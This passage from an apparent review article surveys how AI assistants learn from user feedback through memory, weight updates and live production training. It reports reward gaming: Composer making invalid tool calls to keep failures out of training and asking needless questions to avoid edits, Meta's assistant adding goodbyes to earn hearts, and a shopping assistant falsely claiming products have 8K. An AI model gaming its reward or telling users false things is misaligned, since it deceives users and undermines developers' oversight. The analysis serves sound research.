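Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 and now has 0.3, so $\rho = 3$. If its advantage is +1, the expression is $\min(3, 1.2) = 1.2$, which no longer depends on the token's probability, so the token has no effect on the update. If the advantage is −1, the expression is $\min(-3, -1.2) = -3$, and the update pushes the probability down three times as hard as it would for a fresh response. This can happen when a word appeared in a failed response but the model has since learned to use it well. As responses age, more of their ratios move far from 1, and such pushes become more common. Fallah and colleagues attribute the collapse to this growing mismatch between the old and the current model, though they didn't test which part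 of the mismatch caused it.

SDPO kept improving at an age limit of 50. Its target comes from a slowly changing copy of the model, and Fallah and colleagues think this makes it a better reference than probabilities recorded when the model wrote the response. Another likely reason is that the copy re-evaluates an old response at every update. Once the model's probabilities match the copy's, that response stops changing the model, whereas a stored failure keeps moving the model in the same direction however much it has already changed.

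Even with an age limit of one update, SDPO reached 45.3%, slightly more than REINFORCE++ reached with its best age limit. On this task, the feedback text helped at least as much as replay did.

### Remembering correct answers

The in-context method that did so badly in this experiment filled the prompt with up to 20,000 tokens of past attacks, verdicts and feedback, dropping the oldest records when space ran out. It didn't show the agent its own earlier responses. The rules also changed between scenarios, so a record of past attacks seldom showed how to satisfy the current rules.

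External memory can work much better than this. Wu and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark established this kind of test, store a task and the agent's answer only if the verdict was "correct". For each new task, the agent then sees up to 16 of the most similar stored pairs. Averaged over three inexpensive models of the time, accuracy rose in all seven datasets:

| Tasks | No memory | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers, labelled |
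|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 52.9 | 70.6 | 54.0 |
| Use of software tools | 61.4 | 71.3 | 64.3 |
| Questions over several documents | 48.5 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Database queries, hardest set | 29.6 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Python programming | 37.7 | 41.3 | 35.5 |

The other two datasets also consist of database queries. Adding wrong answers removed most of the gain in diagnosis, even though they were labeled as wrong. When the prompt contained only wrong answers, the models sometimes did worse than with no memory. This may partly explain why the in-context agent failed to resist attacks, since its prompt included failures as well as successes.

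These streams follow the protocol strictly, with one answer and one bit of feedback per task, but they still make learning easy. The feedback is always right and never missing, whereas Google's developers rated 0.6% of turns. The largest gain also came from a task that is more repetitive than those most assistants get. It has 49 possible diagnoses and 1,764 patients, so each diagnosis comes up 36 times on average, and the verdict "correct" confirms the whole answer.

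More elaborate memories don't necessarily help. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) compared more than ten designs on streams where the agent also learns after each task whether it was right. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions and tool use, the average score was 0.54 without memory and 0.59 when the agent retrieved similar past tasks. The paper's own more complex method, which lets the agent prune and reorganise its memory while it works, reached 0.58. Two published designs did worse than no memory, scoring 0.48 and 0.49.

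### When the same task comes back

Memory can help an agent by preparing it for tasks it has never seen or by letting it recognise a task it has seen before. Tablan and colleagues tested an agent on 97 banking tasks, in which it talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. All versions of the agent could search about 700 policy documents. The agent went through all 97 tasks once, then three more times, and kept its memory throughout.

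With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded in 6.4% of conversations without memory, 10.3% when it learned from a one-bit verdict, and 17.0% when it learned from corrections. A correction is the complete list of right actions. The agent receives it after a failed conversation, along with a comparison to what it did, and then writes a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%.

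Nearly all of this improvement came from recognising tasks the agent had already seen. In the first pass, the agent solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections, and chance could explain these differences. Lessons from earlier tasks didn't clearly help with new ones, even towards the end of that pass, when the agent's memory covered almost all the other tasks. With corrections, it solved 18, 16 and 23 tasks in the next three passes. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the lessons didn't carry over to new tasks because each banking task depends on its own rule.

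The agent got one attempt and one piece of feedback each time, so the protocol fits a help desk where different customers bring the same problem. The results don't show that feedback improves answers to new problems.

Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory does more than store answers, because conversations with the simulated customer vary and a memory built by one model helps another. Mistral Large reached 28.9% when it read the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would help the second model too. Only a test on new tasks could show whether the memory holds general rules or stored answers.

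Even after a complete correction, the agent often failed to solve the task. The agent without memory never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections, the agent solved 22 of these at least once, and with verdicts 5. It also repeated its successes less reliably when it learned from corrections, succeeding again on the next pass 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from verdicts. That may be because an agent that learns from verdicts has to find the solution itself, so most of its successes are on easier tasks.

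All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system in the experiment. They ran each condition only once, but they have released the data and the test software. The feedback was always correct, which a real help desk couldn't guarantee.

### Learning the structure that tasks share

Lessons should carry over better when tasks have something in common. Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark around this idea, with help from experts in six fields. In one test, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it gets a higher reward for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the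 database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

The agent gets one attempt at each question and then sees its reward. The table shows the normalised gain (the percentage of the possible improvement that the agent achieved through experience) and the average cost of a run in dollars.

| Model | What the agent keeps | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 | 30.4 |
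| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Facts that Mem0 extracts | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook it revises after each task (ACE) | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Its own notes | 9.4 | 13.3 |

The best result came from leaving the whole history in the prompt, and most memory designs did worse. But Mem0 tied with the full history on GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with notes, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

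A summary can lose details that matter later, or record a wrong guess as fact. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents repeat early mistakes despite feedback that contradicted them. Even the best agent learned almost nothing in three of the six fields: comparing medical studies, working in a codebase and playing poker. The experts had confirmed that there was something to learn in each of the three.

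### Streams without a reaction

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that receive no feedback from users. The agents made one attempt at each task and learned only from what happened during the attempt and their own assessment of it. The experiments combined 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, covering areas including coding, web research and customer service. They compared five memory methods with three models.

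The gains were small. Success rose by an average of 1.37 percentage points with a separate memory for each benchmark, 0.75 points with one memory carried through the benchmarks in turn, and 0.90 points with all the tasks shuffled together. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with self-written memories than without them in all three arrangements. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 1.23 points on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.37.

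Averages this small may be mostly noise. With one combination of model and method, success on customer-service tasks averaged 50% over three task orders, with a spread of ±36 points. ACE, which writes its lessons into the prompt for every task, gained 2.28 points when each benchmark had its own memory but lost 1.26 when the tasks were mixed. A-Mem, which retrieves only relevant notes, gained about 2 points either way. This is the most useful pattern, because it means an assistant that handles many kinds of requests probably shouldn't put all its lessons into every prompt.

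The difference between these gains and the 4 to 18 points that Wu and colleagues got from correct verdicts may not be due to feedback, because the tasks and models also differ. Measuring what a user's reaction adds would require running the same stream with and without it. Asawa and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks make poor streams because their tasks are meant to be independent, which leaves little to learn from one task to the next.

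### Context against weights

None of these memory studies changed the model's weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues, from Apple and the University of California San Diego, compared memory with weight updates on the same streams, using Qwen3.5-9B. Each stream stays in one environment (a codebase, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory or a financial database), so the agent can reuse what it learns about that environment.

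Their in-context methods put whole past attempts into the prompt, including what the environment returned. The best method overall keeps at most one successful attempt per task and stops adding attempts when the space is full. The table shows success rates on the streams, in percent.

| Method | Codebase | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
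| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in the prompt | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Including past attempts in the prompt raised the average by 20.6 points, and adding GRPO raised it by another 2.2. The gain from GRPO is uncertain because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. It also varied with the in-context method. GRPO added 6.3 points to one method that also keeps failed attempts, improving the result in all 20 combinations of environment and task order, but added only 1.1 points to another method that keeps them.

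The agent's behaviour suggests why GRPO and keeping past attempts in the prompt might work together. With past attempts in its prompt, the agent spent less time looking up how the apps worked or where files were. But it also skipped useful checks, and in the database tasks it increasingly submitted an answer without running a single test query. With GRPO added, it resumed many of these checks and still looked up less. GRPO rewards what succeeds on the current task, so it can correct a shortcut that worked only on earlier ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't force the agent to make or skip checks, so they can't confirm that the checks caused the improvement.

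In a deployment, neither method would have the same information. GRPO needs the 16 attempts that the agent made at each task per round, and the in-context methods used them to choose which attempt to keep. In the codebase, the untrained agent succeeded in 13.4% of attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.134)^{16} \approx 0.90.$$

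The agent would then have a correct example to store for nine tasks in ten, compared with about one in seven for an agent with one attempt. The gap is smaller for real tasks because they differ in difficulty, but it is still large. A user who sees only one response can't identify the best of sixteen.

Prompt space is also a limit. The prompt had room for about 76,000 tokens of past attempts, which, with failures included, covered only three to six of the 21 earlier coding tasks. Over thousands of tasks, an assistant would have to discard almost all its past attempts, retrieve them selectively, or move what it has learned into its weights.

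### Why the results disagree

Differences in scoring don't explain why weight updates won in one study and context in the other. On blocks that the agent had not yet trained on, Fallah and colleagues still found SDPO far ahead, at 61.2% against 28.3% for past feedback in the prompt. The two experiments differ in several other ways, though:

| | Fallah and colleagues | Mirtaheri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
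| What the agent has to learn | To keep to its instructions under attack | How one environment works |
| What the tasks share | The type of attack, while the rules change | The files, apps, objects or tables |
| What the prompt contains | Attacks, verdicts and feedback, up to 20,000 tokens | Whole attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens |
| Attempts to choose from when storing one | 1 | 16 per round |
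| Extra text for SDPO | The same good advice each time | A successful attempt at the same task, or a report on the failure |
| Use of each response by SDPO | Repeated, for up to 50 updates | One update |

The type of task probably matters most. A fact about a database is easy to write down, and an agent can use it as soon as it reads it. Resisting pressure is more like a habit. The agent gives in even though its instructions are already in the prompt, so adding more text may not change much. Weight updates can make the right response more likely in every conversation.

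SDPO also learned from very different material on the attacks and the app tasks. Advice to put the system instructions first applies to all attacks. A successful attempt at one app task contains details that may not apply to the next, and an agent that learns to act as if it had already seen the solution may stop looking things up. This could be why SDPO lowered success on the app tasks from 57.7% to 44.8%. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it. Replay can't be the whole explanation, because SDPO did well against attacks even when the system kept responses for only one update.

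To separate the causes, researchers would need to run one model through streams that differ in one respect at a time. They could cross four choices:

- tasks that require facts about an environment, or tasks that require following rules under pressure;
- tasks with the same environment or rules throughout, or with new ones each time;
- a bare verdict, or a verdict with a written explanation;
- one attempt per task for the learner, or sixteen.

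In each of the 16 combinations, the experiments would compare an unchanged agent, an agent with past successes in its prompt, an agent trained using PPO with replay, and an agent trained using SDPO with replay. All four would get the same prompt allowance and feedback.

If context won mainly because of the number of attempts, its lead should shrink sharply when the learner gets only one. If it won because of shared structure, the lead should disappear when every task comes from a new environment. If written advice made SDPO strong against attacks, its performance should drop towards PPO's when both get only a verdict. And if the type of task determines which method wins, context should win on facts and weight updates on rules, whatever the other three choices are.

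It would take fewer resources to start by repeating the Apple streams with one attempt per task. Context would probably still help, since the agents Wu and colleagues tested improved with one attempt and one verdict, but a 20-point gain is much less certain.

### From context into weights

An agent doesn't have to choose between the two for good. It can learn quickly from text in its prompt and later train its weights to behave the same way without that text. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, call this experience distillation. The difficulty is that a teacher with the experience in its prompt would normally have to attempt the task again to show what it has learned. Their method avoids this:

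1. The agent attempts a task several times and keeps a record of what it did and what happened.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, reads a condensed version of the record. At each point in a recorded attempt, it writes what it would do next.
3. The system doesn't carry out the teacher's action. It moves on to the next recorded point and asks again.
4. The agent trains to make the teacher's decisions without seeing the record.

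Suppose the agent tried three wrong doors in a text adventure before finding the key behind a fourth. The teacher has the key's location, so at the first door it writes that it would go to the fourth. The agent learns this decision without replaying the game.

The researchers tested the method on 749 software tasks and six text adventures. On the software tasks, the model succeeded 5.3% of the time without experience and 76.4% with the record in its prompt. After distillation it reached 51.4% without the record, so the share of the gain that it kept was

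$$\frac{51.4 - 5.3}{76.4 - 5.3} \approx 65\%.$$

It kept 93% of the gain on the text adventures. Training the model directly to imitate the recorded attempts kept only 4% of the gain on software and none on the games, because the records contain many of the agent's mistakes. PPO reached 17.7% on the software tasks with 9.6 times as many attempts.

The results depended heavily on who wrote the training text. In a variant tested on two of the games, the agent wrote the attempts and the teacher only scored its tokens, which is close to how SDPO works. The variant kept 9% and 0.4% of the gain, while the standard method kept 97% and 98%. Without the record, the agent rarely tries the right action, so the teacher has few chances to reinforce it. The same problem could limit SDPO when a user's correction describes something the model would almost never do by itself. Resisting an attack is different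 because the untrained agent already did so some of the time.

These results overstate the improvement a deployed assistant could expect. The agent tried each task repeatedly, and for the software tasks the record in the prompt included a successful attempt. The researchers then tested it on the same tasks, so much of the improvement may come from remembering solutions. On 494 software tasks outside the training set, success rose from 4.6% to 8.8%, so the agent did improve on new tasks, but by much less than the headline gain.

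The method doesn't need repeated attempts. A teacher could read a single recorded conversation and the user's correction, then write what the agent should have done at each point. Gou and colleagues haven't tested this, and the teacher would usually learn less from one correction than from a series of attempts ending in success. The method also uses a lot of computation. For the best software result, the teacher wrote nearly three times as much text as the 62 million tokens of experience. When the teacher wrote about a sixth as much text as the experience, the agent kept 32% of the gain instead of 65%.

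Gou and colleagues also repeated the whole process five times on the text adventures, clearing the prompt after each cycle. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0. In the *ReSAIL* experiments, two other self-distillation methods fell below the untrained model by the third cycle. But those agents faced household tasks unlike the ones in training, whereas the text-adventure agents played the same six games in every cycle.

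## Live trials and production systems

Real users, unlike simulated ones, change while an assistant learns. They find out which requests it handles well and how to phrase them, so its success rate can rise even if the model stays the same. Two research trials measured this effect by testing the original model again at the end, alongside the trained one. Companies have since run live learning on a far larger scale but publish much less about it.

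### Button presses during a game

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) trained an agent to play CerealBar, a game in which two partners collect sets of matching cards in a shared 3D world. A person typed instructions, and the agent carried them out one move at a time. The person watched and could press a positive or negative button at any moment, or stop an attempt that was going badly.

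The agent was a specialised neural network, not a large language model. The researchers first trained it on 8,790 instructions from games between two people. They then qualified 108 paid workers, who gave the agent 46,573 instructions in 3,368 games over 11 rounds. After each round, they retrained the agent from scratch on all the data so far.

A move earned a reward $r$ of +1 or −1, depending on which button the person pressed more often before the next move. The software allowed 0.2 seconds for reaction time. About 37% of moves drew no reaction, and many of these received the reward of a later move. For a move $a$, given an instruction $x$ and the agent's view $o$, the update was

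$$c\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,o), \qquad c = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x,o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x,o)}\right).$$

This is a policy gradient without a baseline that treats each move as a separate bandit problem. The factor $c$ is the importance ratio, capped at 1. If the agent once gave a wrong turn a probability of 0.4 and now gives it 0.04, the old complaint counts a tenth as much. The cap prevents the amplified updates from old failures that were possible in the replay experiment by Fallah and colleagues.

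Experienced workers judged a sample of the agent's attempts afterwards, so the evaluation didn't depend on the buttons. The share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%.

Suhr and Artzi then assigned the original and the final agent to games at random, without telling the workers which one they had. The original agent now scored 70.4%, which was 3.7 points higher than before, because people had changed how they used it. For example, they gave fewer hard instructions, and the share of instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7% over the 11 rounds. The final agent scored 83.6%, so training accounted for about 13 points.

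A shorter experiment compared different ways of training. Accuracy in the fourth round was 81.0% when the researchers kept negative reactions and 76.8% when they discarded them. They also started one agent with only 2,114 instructions from human games, about a quarter of the usual number. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but in the first round people rated only 2% of their games with it positively.

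### Feedback from the next turn

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) presents RESPECT, a method that infers a person's reaction from what they say next instead of from feedback buttons. In the paper's game, a worker and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The worker describes three to five of them, often one at a time, and the model has 20 turns to select exactly those shapes.

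The researchers first trained Idefics2, an open model with eight billion parameters that takes text and images as input, on 25 games between people. After each round of live games, the original version of Idefics2 read the conversations and labelled each of the trained model's actions as positive or negative based on the person's reaction, so it didn't need to know the right shape. For example, "Try again" counted as negative, and moving on to the next shape counted as positive. Fewer than one in ten of its positive labels were for actions the person had rejected.

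The simplest update worked best. The researchers trained the model to imitate its own actions with positive labels and ignored the rest, starting from scratch each round with all the data so far. With about 330 games per round, the share of games it completed rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, compared with 100% for pairs of people. Completion was measured separately from the training feedback, and the model was never given the correct selection. The original model completed 33% of its games when the researchers redeployed it in the last round, so users' adaptation explains almost none of the gain.

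The whole experiment included six variants, 7,230 games and $11,180 in payments to workers. Variants that also learned from negative labels did worse. KTO came last, and one KTO variant began to produce invalid commands. This seems to contradict Suhr and Artzi, who found negative feedback useful. The difference may be due to the number of options. The CerealBar agent has five possible moves, so rejecting one narrows the choice considerably, whereas ten shapes allow 1,024 selections.

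In both trials, people were paid to play and needed the agent's cooperation, so they had good reason to react. In CerealBar, they reacted to 63% of moves, a far higher share than in ordinary use. The tasks were also narrow. Chen and colleagues took all their live games from 912 shapes, so each shape appeared three or four times per round, and the model may have partly learned how people describe those shapes. The researchers think the model probably lost some of its general abilities.

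### When to show a suggestion

Cursor is a code editor with its own AI models. SpaceX has bought the company behind it, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor is now called Grok Build. One of its models, Cursor Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or carries on without it.

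Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is +0.15, so the model should show it, but at 10% it is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The break-even probability is 25%. If the reward is $a$ for acceptance and $-c$ for rejection, the break-even probability is $c/(a+c)$, so a developer who wants fewer interruptions can raise $c$. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether more suggestions are possible elsewhere in the code.

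Showing no suggestion always earns a reward of zero, no matter how hard the task is or how strict the user is. This gives the learner a fixed point of comparison, which most assistants lack. But the learner gets no feedback on whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion it withheld. If it wrongly stops making suggestions for some kind of code, it will get little data to correct the mistake.

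Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer, assuming the same number of requests. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would again accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

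These figures use the same signal for training and evaluation. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they come from a randomised test.

### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on longer tasks than Tab. Cursor does most of Composer's reinforcement learning in simulation, using a method related to GRPO that the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Live learning then refines a model that is already good.

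Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the live process in March 2026:

1. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The trainer updates all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers.
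5. If the tests show no significant regression, the company releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that nearly all the data come from the version being trained. The rewards are so noisy that each update still needs a large batch.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that live training is inefficient because the processors are idle for much of the cycle.

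Cursor published three results from A/B tests with Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the company didn't publish the number of users, the length of the tests, the starting rates or any margins of error. It also didn't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. The reward is secret, and Cassano wouldn't discuss it in the interview, so outsiders can't tell whether lasting edits and dissatisfied follow-ups were part of the reward as well as the evaluation.

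The measures may also affect one another. People may complain less because the agent is faster, even if its code is no better. The share of edits that last can also rise if the agent avoids difficult edits, as it learned to do at one point.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this kept the failures out of the training data.

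Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. The data filter removes examples with broken calls, which has the same effect on the update as giving them a reward of 0. Broken calls can spread even if training never reinforces them, because training makes failed genuine attempts less likely and so leaves more probability for everything else, including broken calls. The filter accidentally gave the model a way to earn zero, an option that Tab includes by design.

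Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt with any chance of success is the better choice.

In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it didn't write. Cursor wanted some of this behaviour, since asking is right when a request is ambiguous. But a flaw in the formula meant that the reward never began to favour editing again, however many questions Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

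The team was monitoring how often Composer edited code, so it noticed the drop and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It hasn't published the new formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when the agent doesn't do its job. But this helps only if users' complaints affect the reward. With the broken calls, the filter discarded the examples in which the agent had failed users. Tests before release can have similar gaps. One test Cursor describes for Composer 2 checks whether the agent wrongly edits code when the user has only asked a question, so an agent that edits too little would pass it.

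### Hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta trained a reward model on users' heart reactions and used it to train its assistant. It chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people come back.

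The researchers trained the reward model on a million responses. They increased the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough positive examples. They treated every response without a heart as a negative example, although most of those users had not reacted at all.

They also tested whether a reward model trained on unpaired feedback can learn to compare responses. They took a public dataset of response pairs, randomly removed one response from each pair, and labeled the other positive if people had preferred it and negative otherwise. A reward model trained on these single labels was about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. As in the KTO experiments, however, the labels came from people who had seen both responses, so the result may not hold for real unpaired feedback.

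For the live test, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had the same weights in all three versions, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. In training, the model generated four responses to each prompt, and the reward models' scores determined which one it learned from. Users had no part in these comparisons. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts per version. The rates of hearts in the table come from this A/B test, while helpfulness, safety violations and wrongful refusals were measured on fixed sets of prompts.

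| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the model's tone became more cheerful. However, its helpfulness score fell and safety violations rose slightly.

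At the highest weight, the model also began to end conversations for no reason. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

Most of the increase must have come from changes other than the added goodbyes, probably the warmer tone. If the extra 2.1% of responses with "bye" each earned twice the average number of hearts, the heart rate would rise by only about 2%. Greater factual accuracy is an unlikely cause, because the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

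Meta can also use the reward model to check a new version before release. Across ten earlier models, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But those models hadn't been trained to earn hearts, and the check may be less reliable for models that have. The researchers recommend combining the check with tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

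### Fewer users and longer tasks

The trials and production systems differ greatly in size and speed:

| System | Scale | When feedback arrives | Time between versions | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerealBar agent | 46,573 instructions in total | During the attempt | One round of games | None reported |
| RESPECT | About 330 games per variant and round | Next turn | One round of games | Validation set |
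| Cursor Tab | Over 400 million requests a day | Almost at once | 1.5–2 hours | None reported |
| Composer | Billions of tokens per cycle | Within an hour | About 5 hours | Regression tests, including CursorBench |
| Meta's assistant | A million examples for the reward model | After the response, if at all | 1–2 days of training per version | Predicted hearts, with other tests recommended |

The research trials show that a service with few users could still learn, but it would need favourable conditions. In those trials, the models had a lot of room to improve on a narrow task, and people reacted often. Composer was already good, so its remaining gains were small compared with the noise.

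Small gains are also hard to confirm. Suppose that 10% of Composer interactions originally led to a dissatisfied follow-up and that the 3.13% fall is relative, so the new rate is 9.69%. Detecting this difference at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 142,000 interactions with each of the two versions being compared. A service with 1,000 interactions a day would need more than nine months, and its users' requests might change in that time. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, where small gains would be harder to confirm because each version would have fewer users.

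A weaker starting model would have more room to improve, but users may not tolerate it. Cassano points out in the Sequoia Capital interview that people don't use a bad model, so they don't give it feedback. The CerealBar agent that began at 34.8% could improve because the researchers paid people to keep playing.

If a task takes eight hours and the company releases a new model version every five, every finished task comes from a version that users no longer get. The company must either wait longer between updates or train on older data. Cassano expects the time between updates to grow as tasks get longer. Users will also give fewer reactions when tasks are long, since someone who used to send 30 short requests a day may send only two or three long ones.

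Jackson and colleagues expect these reactions to be clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But it is hard to tell from one verdict on hours of work which of hundreds of steps caused a failure. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial solution for a later model. When the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training software inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. It then uses self-distillation to change the model's behaviour at that step only. This works for mistakes that software can locate, but a user who returns after several hours may know only that the result is wrong. The announcement gives no results from live feedback.

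Later models have moved further towards long tasks. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 had a longer training run, on harder tasks that take several hours. Composer's published gains come from a service where most interactions were short and feedback arrived within an hour, so they may not carry over to tasks that take hours.

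## What happens when user approval becomes the target

Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye because goodbyes earned heart reactions, and Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. These side effects were easy to count. The problem is harder to detect when users like a response that is bad for them. More training then raises the assistant's ratings while making it worse.

A user's first reaction can be a poor guide to an answer's quality. The user may not notice an error, or may enjoy hearing that they are right. People also usually react before they have acted on the answer and seen the results.

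### How a false answer earns more

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on simulated customers' immediate reactions. When a customer needed a screen with 8K resolution, the trained assistant claimed that two of the products had it, although neither did.

A hypothetical example shows why training can favour a false answer. Suppose 60% of customers give a thumbs up to the honest answer, "none of these has 8K". The false answer gets a thumbs up from 90% of the customers who believe it and from none of those who spot the error. If one customer in ten spots the error before rating, the expected approval is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the false answer and 0.60 for the honest one. The honest answer has higher expected approval only if more than a third of customers spot the error before rating.

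Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this bias, just as it doesn't remove a rater's preference for long answers. Showing the customer both answers side by side wouldn't remove it either, because the customer would probably still prefer the false one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training amplifies such a bias. (Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy.) In their idealised model, training with strength $\beta$ changes the original policy $\pi_0$ into

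$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

In the example, this multiplies the odds of the false answer by $e^{0.21\beta}$. If the assistant originally gave the false answer 5% of the time, it now does so 13% of the time at $\beta = 5$ and 78% at $\beta = 20$. The same formula makes agreeable responses rarer when they have lower rewards than corrections.

To see which case is more common, the researchers took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

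Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. They haven't tested this, but almost all feedback on deployed assistants comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

Ratings from real users fit the pattern. *Who's in Charge?* looked in Claude's feedback data for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average, and so did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, approval was well below average, and many expressed regret. People seem to mark down the harm they notice. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would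 have rated a better answer.

Some of the harm also falls on people who can't rate the response, such as the other person in a user's conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

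### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

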